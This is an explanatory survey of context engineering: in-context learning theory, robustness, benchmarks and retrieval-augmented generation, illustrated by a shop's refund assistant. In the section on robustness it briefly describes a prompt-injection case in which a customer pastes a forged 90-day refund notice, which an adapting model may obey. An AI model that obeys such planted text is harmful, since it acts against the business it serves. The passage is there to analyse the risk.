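# Context engineering as an alternative to retraining: adapting language models at inference time

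## What can be changed without retraining a model

Context engineering means choosing, building and revising a language model's input to make the model behave better without permanently changing it. A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before writing each token, it processes all the earlier tokens, which together are called the context. The context can include the developer's instructions, the user's question, documents, search results and the conversation so far. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

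A language model's computation depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Training software runs the model on large amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so the model keeps the facts and patterns of its training data even as the world changes. Its owner can either train it again or change the text it receives as input.

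Suppose a shop's support assistant learned from customer conversations held when the shop gave refunds for 30 days after purchase. The shop has since cut the period to 14 days. If a customer asks for a refund on day 20, the pattern in the assistant's weights leads it to approve the request, which is now wrong.

### Context and weights

Write c for the context, θ for the weights and y for the output, a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T. The model assigns the output a probability p(y | c; θ), which is a product with one factor per token:

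p(y | c; θ) = p(y₁ | c; θ) × p(y₂ | y₁, c; θ) × … × p(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, c; θ)

Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025) start from the same expression in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*. Changing a given model's behaviour requires changing the context c or the parameters θ. A frozen model's θ stays fixed during use, so any adaptation has to come through c.

How can text change what a model does when none of its weights move? In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the answer is attention. Each layer of the model represents every token as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by three weight matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The layer then compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it (and its own), and mixes their values in proportion to how well the keys match. For a query q, keys k₁ … k_n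 of length d and values v₁ … v_n:

share of token j: a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

result: a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_n v_n

The first line, the softmax function, turns the matching scores into positive shares that add up to one. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. The three matrices belong to θ and are the same for every text, while the keys and values depend on the text. If the context contains the sentence "Refunds are possible within 14 days", that sentence adds its own keys and values, which can affect every token of the reply. Because the shares add up to one, each additional token leaves a smaller share for that sentence, which is one reason performance can fall as the context grows.

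The software stores keys and values in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them all for each new token. With full attention, reading T tokens still takes work on the order of T², and writing each further token takes work on the order of T, because the new query must be compared with every stored key (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025, *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*). The cache also grows in proportion to the text. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest windows at around a million tokens and adds that the length a model can use well may be shorter. Deleting the cache and the text after a conversation leaves the model unchanged.

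Fine-tuning changes a model's weights θ by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. At each step the software measures a loss L, which is low when the model gives the desired text a high probability, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it: θ ← θ − η∇L, where η sets the size of the step. Updating every weight of a large model this way takes a lot of memory, so developers often train a LoRA adapter instead. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving W + BA, so that only B and A need training. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 32 (B has 32 columns, A has 32 rows), this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

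### Three kinds of change

Methods for adapting a trained model either change only c, change θ temporarily, or change θ permanently. Each could handle the shop's new rule.

| Method | What changes | How the 14-day rule would reach the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | c | The developer places a few worked replies in the context, one of which refuses a refund on day 20. |
| Retrieval | c | A search program finds the current returns policy and inserts it ahead of the customer's question. |
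| Revised notes | c | After a colleague corrects one wrong refund, the system adds "14 days, no longer 30" to the notes that the assistant reads every time. |
| Test-time training | θ, temporarily | The system trains some of the weights on the new policy for a few steps, answers with the altered weights, then restores the old ones. |
| Fine-tuning | θ, permanently | The shop trains the model on conversations that apply the 14-day rule and puts the new weights into service. |

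With the first three methods, the 30-day habit stays in the weights, and the text has to override it every time. If the search program misses the policy document, the assistant is likely to go back to granting refunds on day 20. But staff can read the rule, correct it in a minute and copy it to another model. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists these as general advantages of context over weights.

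Test-time training changes a model's weights, although writers often group it with context methods. In Wang and colleagues' notation, a model that keeps the earlier material C in its input answers a request x from p(y | C, x; θ₀). A model that has encoded C by test-time training answers from p(y | x; θ_C) without C in its input, where θ_C contains a subset of weights trained on C. The system resets that subset to its old values when C is no longer needed.

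Training a model on a text is also different from giving it the text to read, and the two can produce very different answers. Wang and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction to train an off-the-shelf model, Qwen3.5-27B, on invented one-sentence facts, such as the registry code of a made-up wharf. When they then asked about the facts, the model gave the right value 1.5% of the time, although the facts averaged about 11 tokens and would have fit in any model's context. Better ways of encoding the facts raised the figure a great deal, so 1.5% is not a ceiling for the approach.

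People group test-time training with retrieval and prompting mostly because all three happen while a trained model is in use, a period researchers call "test time" or "inference time". *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025), for instance, treats test-time training and retrieval together as "generalization during deployment". Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, also group methods by timing, but they chose the label "deployment-time" because they think "inference-time" would misdescribe a category that includes weight updates. The methods often share a purpose too, which is to let one document or conversation temporarily influence the model's answers.

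KV caches and temporary weight updates are also related mathematically. Attention stores the link between each key and its value explicitly in the cache. Some forms of test-time training store the same links in a small network inside the model, which is trained during inference to predict each value from its key. Tandon and colleagues point out that replacing this network with a particular estimator that has no trained parameters turns the procedure into ordinary self-attention. A KV cache and a temporary weight update can therefore be seen as two ways of storing what the model has just read. In practice, though, a temporary update requires access to the weights, computing power for training, and a reliable reset. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) lists the reset as the main engineering burden, since an imperfect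 one lets material from one user's session leak into the next.

Whether an update is temporary or permanent depends on how long the system keeps it, so this distinction is less sharp than the one between c and θ. A LoRA adapter can be either. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) describes systems that train an adapter on a single text as a stand-in for that text, while a company that fine-tunes a model may keep its adapter for years. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) studied agents, meaning models that work in a loop with tools. They let an adapter persist over a series of tasks in one environment, so the update was lasting for that deployment but left the base model unchanged for everyone else.

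### How "context engineering" got its name

The practice of context engineering is older than the term. In June 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, wrote that "context engineering" described the core skill better than "prompt engineering", the established name for wording instructions well. Chase (2025), in *The rise of "context engineering"*, took up the term on 23 June, crediting Lütke and two others, and remarked that people who build agents had been doing this for a year or two. *How and when to build multi agent systems*, a post from Chase's company, LangChain, credits a blog post by the AI company Cognition with introducing the term, so its exact origin is open to argument. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, endorsed the term within days. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought it would last because most people had come to hear "prompt engineering" as a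 pretentious name for typing into a chatbot, but would guess the meaning of "context engineering" more accurately.

Breunig (2025), in *Why “Context Engineering” Matters*, recalls complaints that "context engineering" was yet another marketing term, and a commenter who predicted the skill would last a month. Within that month, searches for the term had passed a quarter of the volume for "prompt engineering". Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, reports that a handbook was on the way by October 2026.

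Definitions followed quickly, and they disagree in ways that matter. Mei and colleagues, in July 2025, gave the most formal one. They split the context into components (instructions, outside knowledge, tool descriptions, memory of earlier exchanges, the current state of affairs, the user's request) and let a function assemble them. Context engineering is then the search for the set of functions F that gives the best average result over a range of tasks τ:

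F* = argmax over F of E[ Reward( P_θ(Y | C_F(τ)), Y*_τ ) ], subject to |C| ≤ L_max

Here C_F(τ) is the context that the functions build for task τ, Y*_τ is the ideal answer, and L_max is the length limit. The goal is to optimise the functions that build contexts, not any single context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) dates to September 2025, defines the field more practically, as strategies for "curating and maintaining the optimal set of tokens" while the model runs. It stresses that this choice recurs every time the system calls the model. Zhang and colleagues give the broadest and simplest definition, which covers methods that improve a model's behaviour by constructing or modifying its inputs "rather than altering its weights".

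Sources disagree about whether context engineering includes writing a fixed instruction, such as the 14-day rule that the shop's developer types once and never changes. Zhang and colleagues include it. Mei and colleagues call it prompt engineering, an older practice, and Anthropic similarly distinguishes writing a prompt once from curating a context continually. Chase treats prompt engineering as part of context engineering, which seems the most sensible view, since a fixed instruction and a retrieved policy act on the model in the same way. Sources also disagree about how much context to supply, which is a question for experiments. Anthropic recommends the smallest set of informative tokens that does the job, while Zhang and colleagues argue for long, detailed collections of advice from which the model can pick out what is relevant.

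All three definitions are compatible with fixed weights, although only Zhang and colleagues state this explicitly. In the formula of Mei and colleagues, θ is fixed and the search runs over F alone, and Anthropic's definition concerns tokens. Test-time training, which updates weights, falls outside all three. *Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives a much broader account, tracing the practice back more than twenty years to devices that sensed a user's location or activity. This account is useful as history, but as a definition it covers so much of interface design that it no longer separates a change of context from a change of weights.

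### What "robust" means

The main claim for these methods is often that they make a model more robust. "Robust" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a method can do well by one meaning and badly by another.

In the first sense, a robust model keeps its performance under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs it was trained on and those it receives in use. For example, the shop might open in a second country, where customers phrase things differently and ask about customs duties. Researchers measure this kind of robustness by comparing the model's scores on familiar and shifted inputs. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes a common assumption in such work, called covariate shift, that the inputs change while the correct answer to any given input stays the same. The paper also extends the idea from inputs to whole tasks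 by training models on one region of a space of tasks and testing them outside it. The new refund rule changes the right answers while the questions stay the same, so a model could handle foreign customers perfectly and still get every day-20 refund wrong.

A higher score on shifted inputs does not by itself show that a model has become more robust, because its score on familiar inputs may have risen just as much. Suppose the assistant answers 90% of familiar questions correctly and 70% of those from the new country. One method raises these figures to 95% and 75%, which leaves the gap at 20 points. Another keeps the first at 90% and raises the second to 80%, which halves the gap. If a study reports only the shifted score, readers cannot tell whether the gap has narrowed. *CG-TTRL* (2025), which combines test-time training with selected examples in the context, reports both kinds of score.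 After training on one set of mathematics problems, the models usually improved on that set, on other mathematics tests and on questions from outside mathematics. These are gains under shift, but they are gains in robustness only if the gap also narrowed.

The second sense concerns changes that should make no difference, such as a rephrased question, a typing error or reordered examples. Researchers test a model on many versions of the same problem and report the worst score, the spread between best and worst, or how often the answer changes. They don't rely on the average alone because an assistant can still have a respectable average score if it applies the 14-day rule to "Can I return this?" but not to "Can I send this back?"

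The third sense is robustness to hostile input, which is text written to make the model misbehave. For example, a customer might paste in a forged notice saying that the shop now gives refunds for 90 days. The usual measure is the share of attacks that succeed. It should be reported alongside ordinary performance, because an assistant that refuses every request also resists every attack. This sense can conflict with the first. Adaptation through context works only if text in the context can override what the model learned in training, and a forged notice enters the context in the same way as a real one.

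## Learning from examples in the prompt

The simplest way to adapt a frozen model is to put a few worked examples in front of the question. Suppose the shop wants its assistant to sort incoming messages into "refund", "delivery" and "other". The developer copies six old messages into the context, writes the correct label after each, then adds a new message and leaves its label blank. The model continues the text as it always does, and the most probable continuation is usually one of the three labels. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call the examples demonstrations, exemplars or "shots", so a prompt with six of them is a six-shot prompt.

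The effect became widely known in 2020, when Brown and colleagues described it in OpenAI's GPT-3. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), they defined it as using knowledge from pre-training (the first phase of training, on general text) to infer and perform a new task from the context alone. Their definition covered plain-language instructions as well as examples, but much of the research since has focused on examples, which experimenters can count, reorder and corrupt.

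### From demonstrations to a prediction

With K demonstrations, each an input xᵢ and its label yᵢ, the model's answer to a new input x comes from the distribution

p(y | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_K, y_K, x; θ)

When a model learns from examples in the prompt, the context c in p(y | c; θ) consists of the demonstrations and the new input. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) reported that accuracy could range from almost random to the level of the best systems of the time, depending on which K examples were chosen.

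In the shop's case, attention carries information about each message to the position of the label that follows it, so the keys and values there represent something like "complaint about a late parcel, labelled delivery". At the last position, just after the new message, the query matches some of those label positions better than others, and attention mixes in their values, giving more weight to the better matches. The model might then give "delivery" a probability of 0.85.

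### Recognizing a task or learning one

Demonstrations can help a model identify a familiar task or learn a new rule. Sorting customer messages by subject is familiar because the model's training data will have contained many similar texts, so the examples mainly show which task the developer has in mind and what format to use. But if the shop labels a message "K" when it concerns an order above €100 sent abroad, and "M" otherwise, the model has to infer the rule from the pairs because no training text contains it.

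Researchers have tried to separate these two effects by corrupting the labels. Wrong labels should do little harm if the examples only point to a familiar task, since the messages and the set of labels still identify it, but they should ruin the answers if the model learns the rule from the pairs. In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones and found that accuracy dropped only a little, which suggested that the models were recognizing a familiar task. According to *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), a later study found that this was true of small models, but that large ones did start to learn from switched labels. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that in-context learning goes beyond memorization of the training text but does not amount to running an independent symbolic algorithm.

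### Three accounts of the mechanism

Xie and colleagues proposed a Bayesian account in 2021, which Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, count among the most influential. On this view, pre-training gives the model a prior, meaning a set of starting probabilities, over possible tasks. Each demonstration then shifts probability towards the tasks that would have made it likely:

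p(task | demonstrations) ∝ p(task) × p(demonstration 1 | task) × … × p(demonstration K | task)

The model's prediction is an average over tasks, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose a model initially assigns 95% to "label by subject" and 5% to "label by urgency", and each demonstration is four times as likely under "urgency" as under "subject". The probability of "urgency" rises to 46% after two demonstrations and 93% after four. A few examples are enough because the model only has to choose between tasks it has already learned.

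Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a version of this in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They assumed that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden tasks, and showed that a model can then pick up one of those tasks efficiently from examples in a prompt, even though such prompts look unlike ordinary training text. They concluded that in their setting, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it. The evidence for this account consists of proofs under stated assumptions and results like those of Min and colleagues. Taken literally, the account implies that if a task has zero prior probability, adding demonstrations can't raise it.

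Other researchers think the model runs a small learning algorithm inside its layers. Let each demonstration be a vector xᵢ with a number yᵢ, and let a linear predictor w·x start from w = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error ½Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)², with step size η, gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. Its prediction for a new x is

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

An attention layer without the softmax computes the same sum if the xᵢ are the keys, the yᵢ are the values and x is the query. One layer can therefore imitate one step of training without changing its weights.

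Several studies found this kind of behaviour in small transformers trained on regression problems. As Dherin and colleagues point out, these results assumed linear layers and prompts made of regression pairs, and critics found differences between in-context learning and real gradient descent. According to *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Fu and colleagues have argued that trained transformers must instead use a second-order method, which also takes the curvature of the error into account. In *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, Wibisono and Wang object that theories often assume a model is trained on neat pairs of x and y, while language models learn from web text that contains few such pairs.

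Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the parts of the model responsible for learning from the prompt. In 2022 they described induction heads. Heads are the attention computations that a transformer layer runs in parallel, and an induction head searches the context for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "delivery" followed "late parcel" once, such a head makes "delivery" more likely after the next "late parcel". These heads formed during training at about the time when models abruptly got better at using earlier text, and removing them from small models damaged that ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened at about the same time.

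The three accounts conflict less than they seem to. A Bayesian model describes which answers a language model gives, gradient descent is a possible procedure for producing them, and an induction head is a mechanism that could carry out part of a procedure.

### The implicit-update identity

Dherin and colleagues proved in a few lines that reading a context is equivalent, in a precise but narrow sense, to changing the model's weights.

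Take one linear layer with weight matrix W. Without any context, the attention layer below passes it a vector x and it outputs Wx. With context, attention mixes in other values, so the linear layer receives x + d and outputs W(x + d) = Wx + Wd. We want a change of weights ΔW that produces this same output from x alone:

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + Wd, which requires ΔW x = Wd

For any x other than zero, the following matrix works:

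ΔW = (Wd)xᵀ / |x|²

To check it, multiply by x. Since xᵀx = |x|², the result is Wd.

For example, suppose W has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), with x = (1, 2) and d = (1, 0). With context, the output is W(x + d) = W(2, 2) = (4, 4). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (0.4, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.4), and (W + ΔW)x is also (4, 4).

In a transformer block, W is the first layer of the small network that follows attention. Everything after W receives the same input either way, so the block's output is also the same. ΔW is a column times a row, the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the text, to later blocks, and to blocks with layer normalization, a rescaling step that real transformers use.

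Dherin and colleagues also tested the formula on a one-block transformer trained from scratch on linear functions. At every checkpoint, the model's loss with the demonstrations in context matched its loss with the altered weights and no demonstrations. The formula is an identity that has to hold, so the match confirms the algebra and the code but doesn't show how well the model learns.

The identity holds for any d, even when the network is untrained and has random weights, or when the context is nonsense. It therefore does not show that a context generalizes the way fine-tuning does.

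ΔW also depends on x, so each query gets its own update, whereas fine-tuning applies one weight change to every later input. In the example above, multiplying ΔW by the vector (2, −1) gives zero, so the update that reproduces the context's effect on the original query has no effect on this one. The context may still affect this query, but through a different d, which attention computes separately. How well a context generalizes depends on how d varies across queries, which the identity does not determine.

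Dherin and colleagues also show that reading a context token by token gives a series of updates with the form of gradient steps. The loss at step i is trace(ΔᵢᵀW), where the matrix Δᵢ comes from the difference the next token makes. But one can write any sequence of matrices this way by choosing a loss for each step to fit the change that occurred. Fine-tuning lowers a loss that measures errors on the training examples, and the proof does not show that the implicit steps also lower such a loss. The paper itself cites experiments in which in-context learning and fine-tuning generalized differently.

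### Tasks outside the training range

The Bayesian account predicts that models will struggle with tasks that training never covered. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, by Chase Goddard and colleagues, tested this on small transformers. Each task was defined by a direction w in ten-dimensional space. The model saw 50 pairs of an input x and the number w·x, and had to predict w·x for new inputs. During training, the directions all lay within an angle φ of one fixed direction. The researchers trained twelve models, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, then tested each on directions from the whole sphere.

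Models with φ below about 120° did well only on tasks from their training range. From about 120° upwards, they did about equally well in every direction, including almost the exact opposite of the centre of that range. Adding noise to the labels moved the threshold to about 135°. An ideal Bayesian reasoner whose prior is the training distribution could not do this, because it would always settle on a direction inside the range. The transformers outperformed it on the excluded tasks, so they had not learned exact Bayesian inference over their training tasks. With few examples, though, the narrowly trained models outperformed ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, on tasks from their own range.

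In ten dimensions, the directions within 120° of a fixed one make up about 94% of the sphere, and those within 135° make up more than 99%. Full generalization therefore came only after training had covered nearly all possible tasks by volume, although the missing tasks were also the least like those in training. The number of tasks mattered as well as their spread. Among another 480 models, each trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, those trained on too few fitted the training data but failed on anything new. Models trained on many similar tasks generalized within the range of those tasks, and generalizing beyond it required many dissimilar tasks. The researchers saw similar transitions in nonlinear regression but did not test language models.

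The shape of the training distribution also affects how easily a model adapts to unusual tasks. Azizian and Hasan compared light-tailed distributions, where extreme tasks almost never occur, with heavy-tailed ones, where they occasionally do. Suppose a single number describes each task and a new task has the value 6. A standard normal distribution gives that value a density of about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom gives it a density roughly 350,000 times as high. A model that learned the heavy-tailed prior needs far less evidence from the demonstrations in its prompt to infer the unusual task.

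Heavy tails also make generalization harder when training data is limited. The few extreme tasks in a training set don't represent extreme tasks well in general, so a model needs more training tasks before it performs as well on new tasks as on those it has seen. Azizian and Hasan proved bounds for both this effect and the benefit of heavier tails, which help a model select the right task under distribution shift. They checked the predictions on numerical problems such as random processes that drift back towards an average. Their theory allows for long dependencies like those in text, but it can't be used to determine how heavy-tailed a web-scale training set should be.

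### Wrong labels and larger models

Demonstrations often contain mistakes, and one way to limit the damage is to spread attention more evenly, so that no single demonstration dominates as easily. Dividing the matching scores by an extra factor τ, the attention temperature, on top of the usual √d does this when τ is above 1. For two positions with scores of 2 and 0, the shares of attention are 88% and 12% at τ = 1, and 73% and 27% at τ = 2.

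Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, worked out the best attention temperature τ for linear regression with a simplified form of softmax. With many demonstrations, the best temperature tends towards the ratio of the input variance at inference to the input variance in training, so doubling the variance calls for about twice the temperature. Label noise also raises the best temperature, though this effect fades as the number of demonstrations grows. Changes in the inputs' variance harmed performance in this model, but changes in their mean did not.

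They then tried the idea on Llama2-7B, a language model from 2023, using science questions and demonstrations, some of which had wrong but related answers. Adjusting the temperature improved the model's answers, even when 60% of the demonstrations were wrong, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong ones. The exact formula doesn't cover such a model, so they used a rule of thumb derived from it. The method doesn't change the model's weights, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model normally don't have.

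Size might also protect a model. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, considered an adversary who can shift the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ. For a single layer of linear attention on regression tasks, they derived this limit on the worst-case error:

worst-case error ≤ normal error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + terms of order 1/N

Here d is the number of input dimensions, m is the size of each attention head, N is the number of demonstrations, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that do not depend on ρ, m or N. By their analysis, the largest shift the model can tolerate grows at least as fast as √m, so a model with heads four times as large can tolerate at least twice the shift. In simulations, the exponent of m was 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5.

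The evidence from real language models is much weaker. The researchers tested 21 of them, with up to 7 billion weights, by flipping some of the labels in two-way classification tasks. They recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight demonstrations, this share rose from 0.44 to 0.51 and then 0.59 for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. But once more than half the labels are wrong, the demonstrations mostly teach the opposite rule. A model that still answers correctly is relying on what it already knew, so the measure rewards ignoring the examples. (The paper also gives 0.5 as the top of its test range, which is hard to square with a score of 0.59.)

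Zhang, Zhang and Liu also report that models with less than 70% accuracy on clean demonstrations had almost no robustness. This follows from their definition, since such models are below the cut-off before any labels are flipped. With four demonstrations, the 7-billion-parameter model tolerated slightly less flipping than the 3-billion-parameter one (0.57 against 0.60), which the paper attributes to the larger model having fewer layers. The claim that larger models are more robust has been proved for linear regression but is still a conjecture for language models.

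### Order, wording and the number of examples

Early users of in-context learning found that small changes to a prompt could change the results, and much research confirmed this. Longer context windows then made it practical to supply hundreds of demonstrations or more, which researchers call many-shot prompting. In 2024 Agarwal and colleagues found that adding demonstrations improved performance on language and non-language problems, though their main results came from one model.

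de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, ran one of the largest tests of these effects, with about 1.89 million predictions from each of four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. The nine tasks were formal puzzles, such as deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an even number of zeros or whether a list of moves solves a maze. The models had to rely on the demonstrations, because general knowledge helps little with such puzzles. De Wynter varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 100, along with their order, their mix of labels and the wording of the instructions. In one condition random words replaced the instructions altogether.

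Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations, far more than the handful that many prompts contain. With that many, order and label mix made little difference, and prompts with nonsense instructions came close to the normal ones or matched them. De Wynter explains this with a Bayesian reading of the prompt, in which the instructions contribute one factor to the probability of an answer and each demonstration contributes another, so a hundred demonstrations far outweigh one set of instructions. This robustness does not extend to short prompts, where the answer depends on only a few examples.

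Adding demonstrations made the models more robust to irrelevant changes in the prompt, but not to distribution shift. Accuracy fell as the test inputs moved away from the distribution of the demonstrations, especially with chain-of-thought prompts, which make the model write out its steps, and with instructions that a model had optimized.

De Wynter uses a strict definition from learning theory, under which a model has learned a task only if its error stays low whatever distribution the new inputs come from. By that standard, in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one. Accuracy on closely related puzzles differed by up to 31%, and older methods such as decision trees beat the models' average on half of the tasks. The study excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and used puzzles where background knowledge helps little. Such knowledge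 helps more with the assistant's message-sorting task, so these results probably understate what demonstrations can do for ordinary language tasks.

Improving the demonstrations may help when adding more does not. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, added machine-written explanations to each example. Earlier work had explained only the correct label, but they included an argument for every possible label. For a new input, the model writes an argument for each label before it decides. They used eight demonstrations from familiar datasets and tested on eight other datasets designed to defeat reliance on superficial patterns, for example by using pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning.

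GPT-4o's average accuracy on the eight shifted datasets rose from 72.3% with plain demonstrations to 77.2%, with gains on every one. On familiar data, it did slightly worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another (91.0% to 90.3%) and clearly worse at spotting paraphrases (83.7% to 78.9%). For paraphrases, the gap between familiar and shifted data shrank from 18.5 points to 8, but nearly half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on familiar data. A developer who expects mostly familiar inputs would be better off with plain demonstrations, which also use far fewer tokens.

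### Learning new knowledge from the context

In most of these experiments, a model has to infer a simple pattern. Adapting a model at work often means giving it much richer material, such as a manual or a set of regulations, and expecting it to follow it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context learning, and their benchmark for it, *CL-bench*, has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Domain experts wrote the material around knowledge that models were unlikely to have seen in training. They invented a legal system for a fictional country, altered real facts and definitions, and drew on obscure or very recent documents. The context averages about 10,000 tokens and contains everything a model needs, so a model cannot fail because a search program missed something. The model that the researchers tested without the context solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

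With the context, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average in February 2026. GPT-5.1 came first with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1%. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% to 23.7%.

These figures need careful interpretation because the scoring is strict. Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria, independently, would solve only 24% of tasks. In one typical failure, Gemini 3 Pro was given the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones, and the user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods, using a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. The model correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan omitted the required airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number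 or the destination. It met two of the four criteria, so it scored zero.

Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failed answers ignored something in the context and 60% to 66% misapplied something, with many doing both. Stronger models tended to ignore less, but they misapplied the context about as often as weaker ones. Scores were lowest, at about 12%, where the model had to discover a law from data or work within a simulated environment, and about six percentage points higher where the context stated the rules. This matches the experience with demonstrations, since working out a rule from cases is harder than applying a written one. The shop should therefore state its €100 rule in words if it can, and use examples to illustrate it.

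A companion benchmark has newer scores. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes its 405 tasks, which are based on messy everyday material such as group communication, fragmented notes and activity records. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that twelve models solved 14.5% of the tasks on average, and that GPT-5.5 did best with 22.2%. All the scores rose a great deal when answers no longer had to meet every criterion, but the ranking stayed much the same. The low scores are therefore better for comparing models than for judging how much a model learns from a context. Models released since these tests may do considerably better.

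Methods for handling context have not yet made up for these weaknesses on the original benchmark. In July 2026, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* compared twelve existing methods with placing the full context in the prompt and found only limited gains.

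## Retrieving outside documents

The tasks in CL-bench came with all the material a model needed, but in ordinary use a system has to find that material first. The shop may have thousands of pages of policies, manuals and old announcements, too many to include with every question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches the collection for text relevant to the question and places the best matches in the context.

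### How a RAG system answers a question

Suppose a customer asks a shop, "Can I send back a kettle I bought three weeks ago?" Before the question arrives, software splits the shop's documents into chunks of up to about a thousand tokens. Neighbouring chunks often overlap, so a sentence cut off at the end of one appears whole in the next. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, and the system stores the vectors in an index. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

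When the question comes in, the embedding model turns it into a vector q too. The system ranks the chunks by how closely their vectors d align with q:

similarity(q, d) = q·d / (|q| |d|)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. If the question is (0.8, 0.6), the returns policy is (0.6, 0.8) and a guide to descaling kettles is (1, 0), the policy scores 0.96 and the guide 0.80, so the policy ranks first.

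Sparse retrieval, the older alternative to dense retrieval, scores the words that a question and a chunk share, and its standard method is BM25. Sparse retrieval is good at finding an exact product code but may miss a policy that says "returns" when the customer writes "send back". *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) also lists hybrids of the two.

Many systems then rerank the results with a second model, which reads the question together with each candidate chunk and scores the pair. This captures more detail than comparing two vectors made separately, but the model has to run again for every pair, so the system uses it only on a short list. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, retrieved the 20 best chunks by vector similarity and kept the top four after reranking. The system then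 inserts the remaining chunks ahead of the question, usually with an instruction to rely on them, and the language model writes its answer.

Retrieval can lose evidence. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that chunking can break evidence into fragments and that the top few results may not cover everything the answer needs.

### The original formula

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched 21 million chunks of Wikipedia, each 100 words long. It computed the probability of an output y for a question x by summing over the K best passages z:

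p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The retriever supplies p(z | x), which is proportional to the exponential of the dot product of the question and passage vectors. The language model takes one passage at a time and supplies the probability of the answer given the question and that passage. Suppose the retriever gives the current returns policy a weight of 0.7 and an old announcement 0.3, and the model gives the answer "14 days" a probability of 0.9 given the policy and 0.1 given the announcement. The answer's total probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A variant of the formula computes the sum separately for each token, so one answer can draw on several passages.

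Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned the language model and the part of the retriever that encodes questions, so the first RAG system involved retraining. Systems today commonly leave the model frozen and put all the retrieved passages into one context, where the model's attention mechanism weights them.

In "Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks", the experiment most relevant to adaptation changed only the index of documents the system searched. The system had to name the holders of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the index and the year didn't match, accuracy was 12% or lower. Replacing the documents updated the system's answers without further training.

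### Search that the model conducts itself

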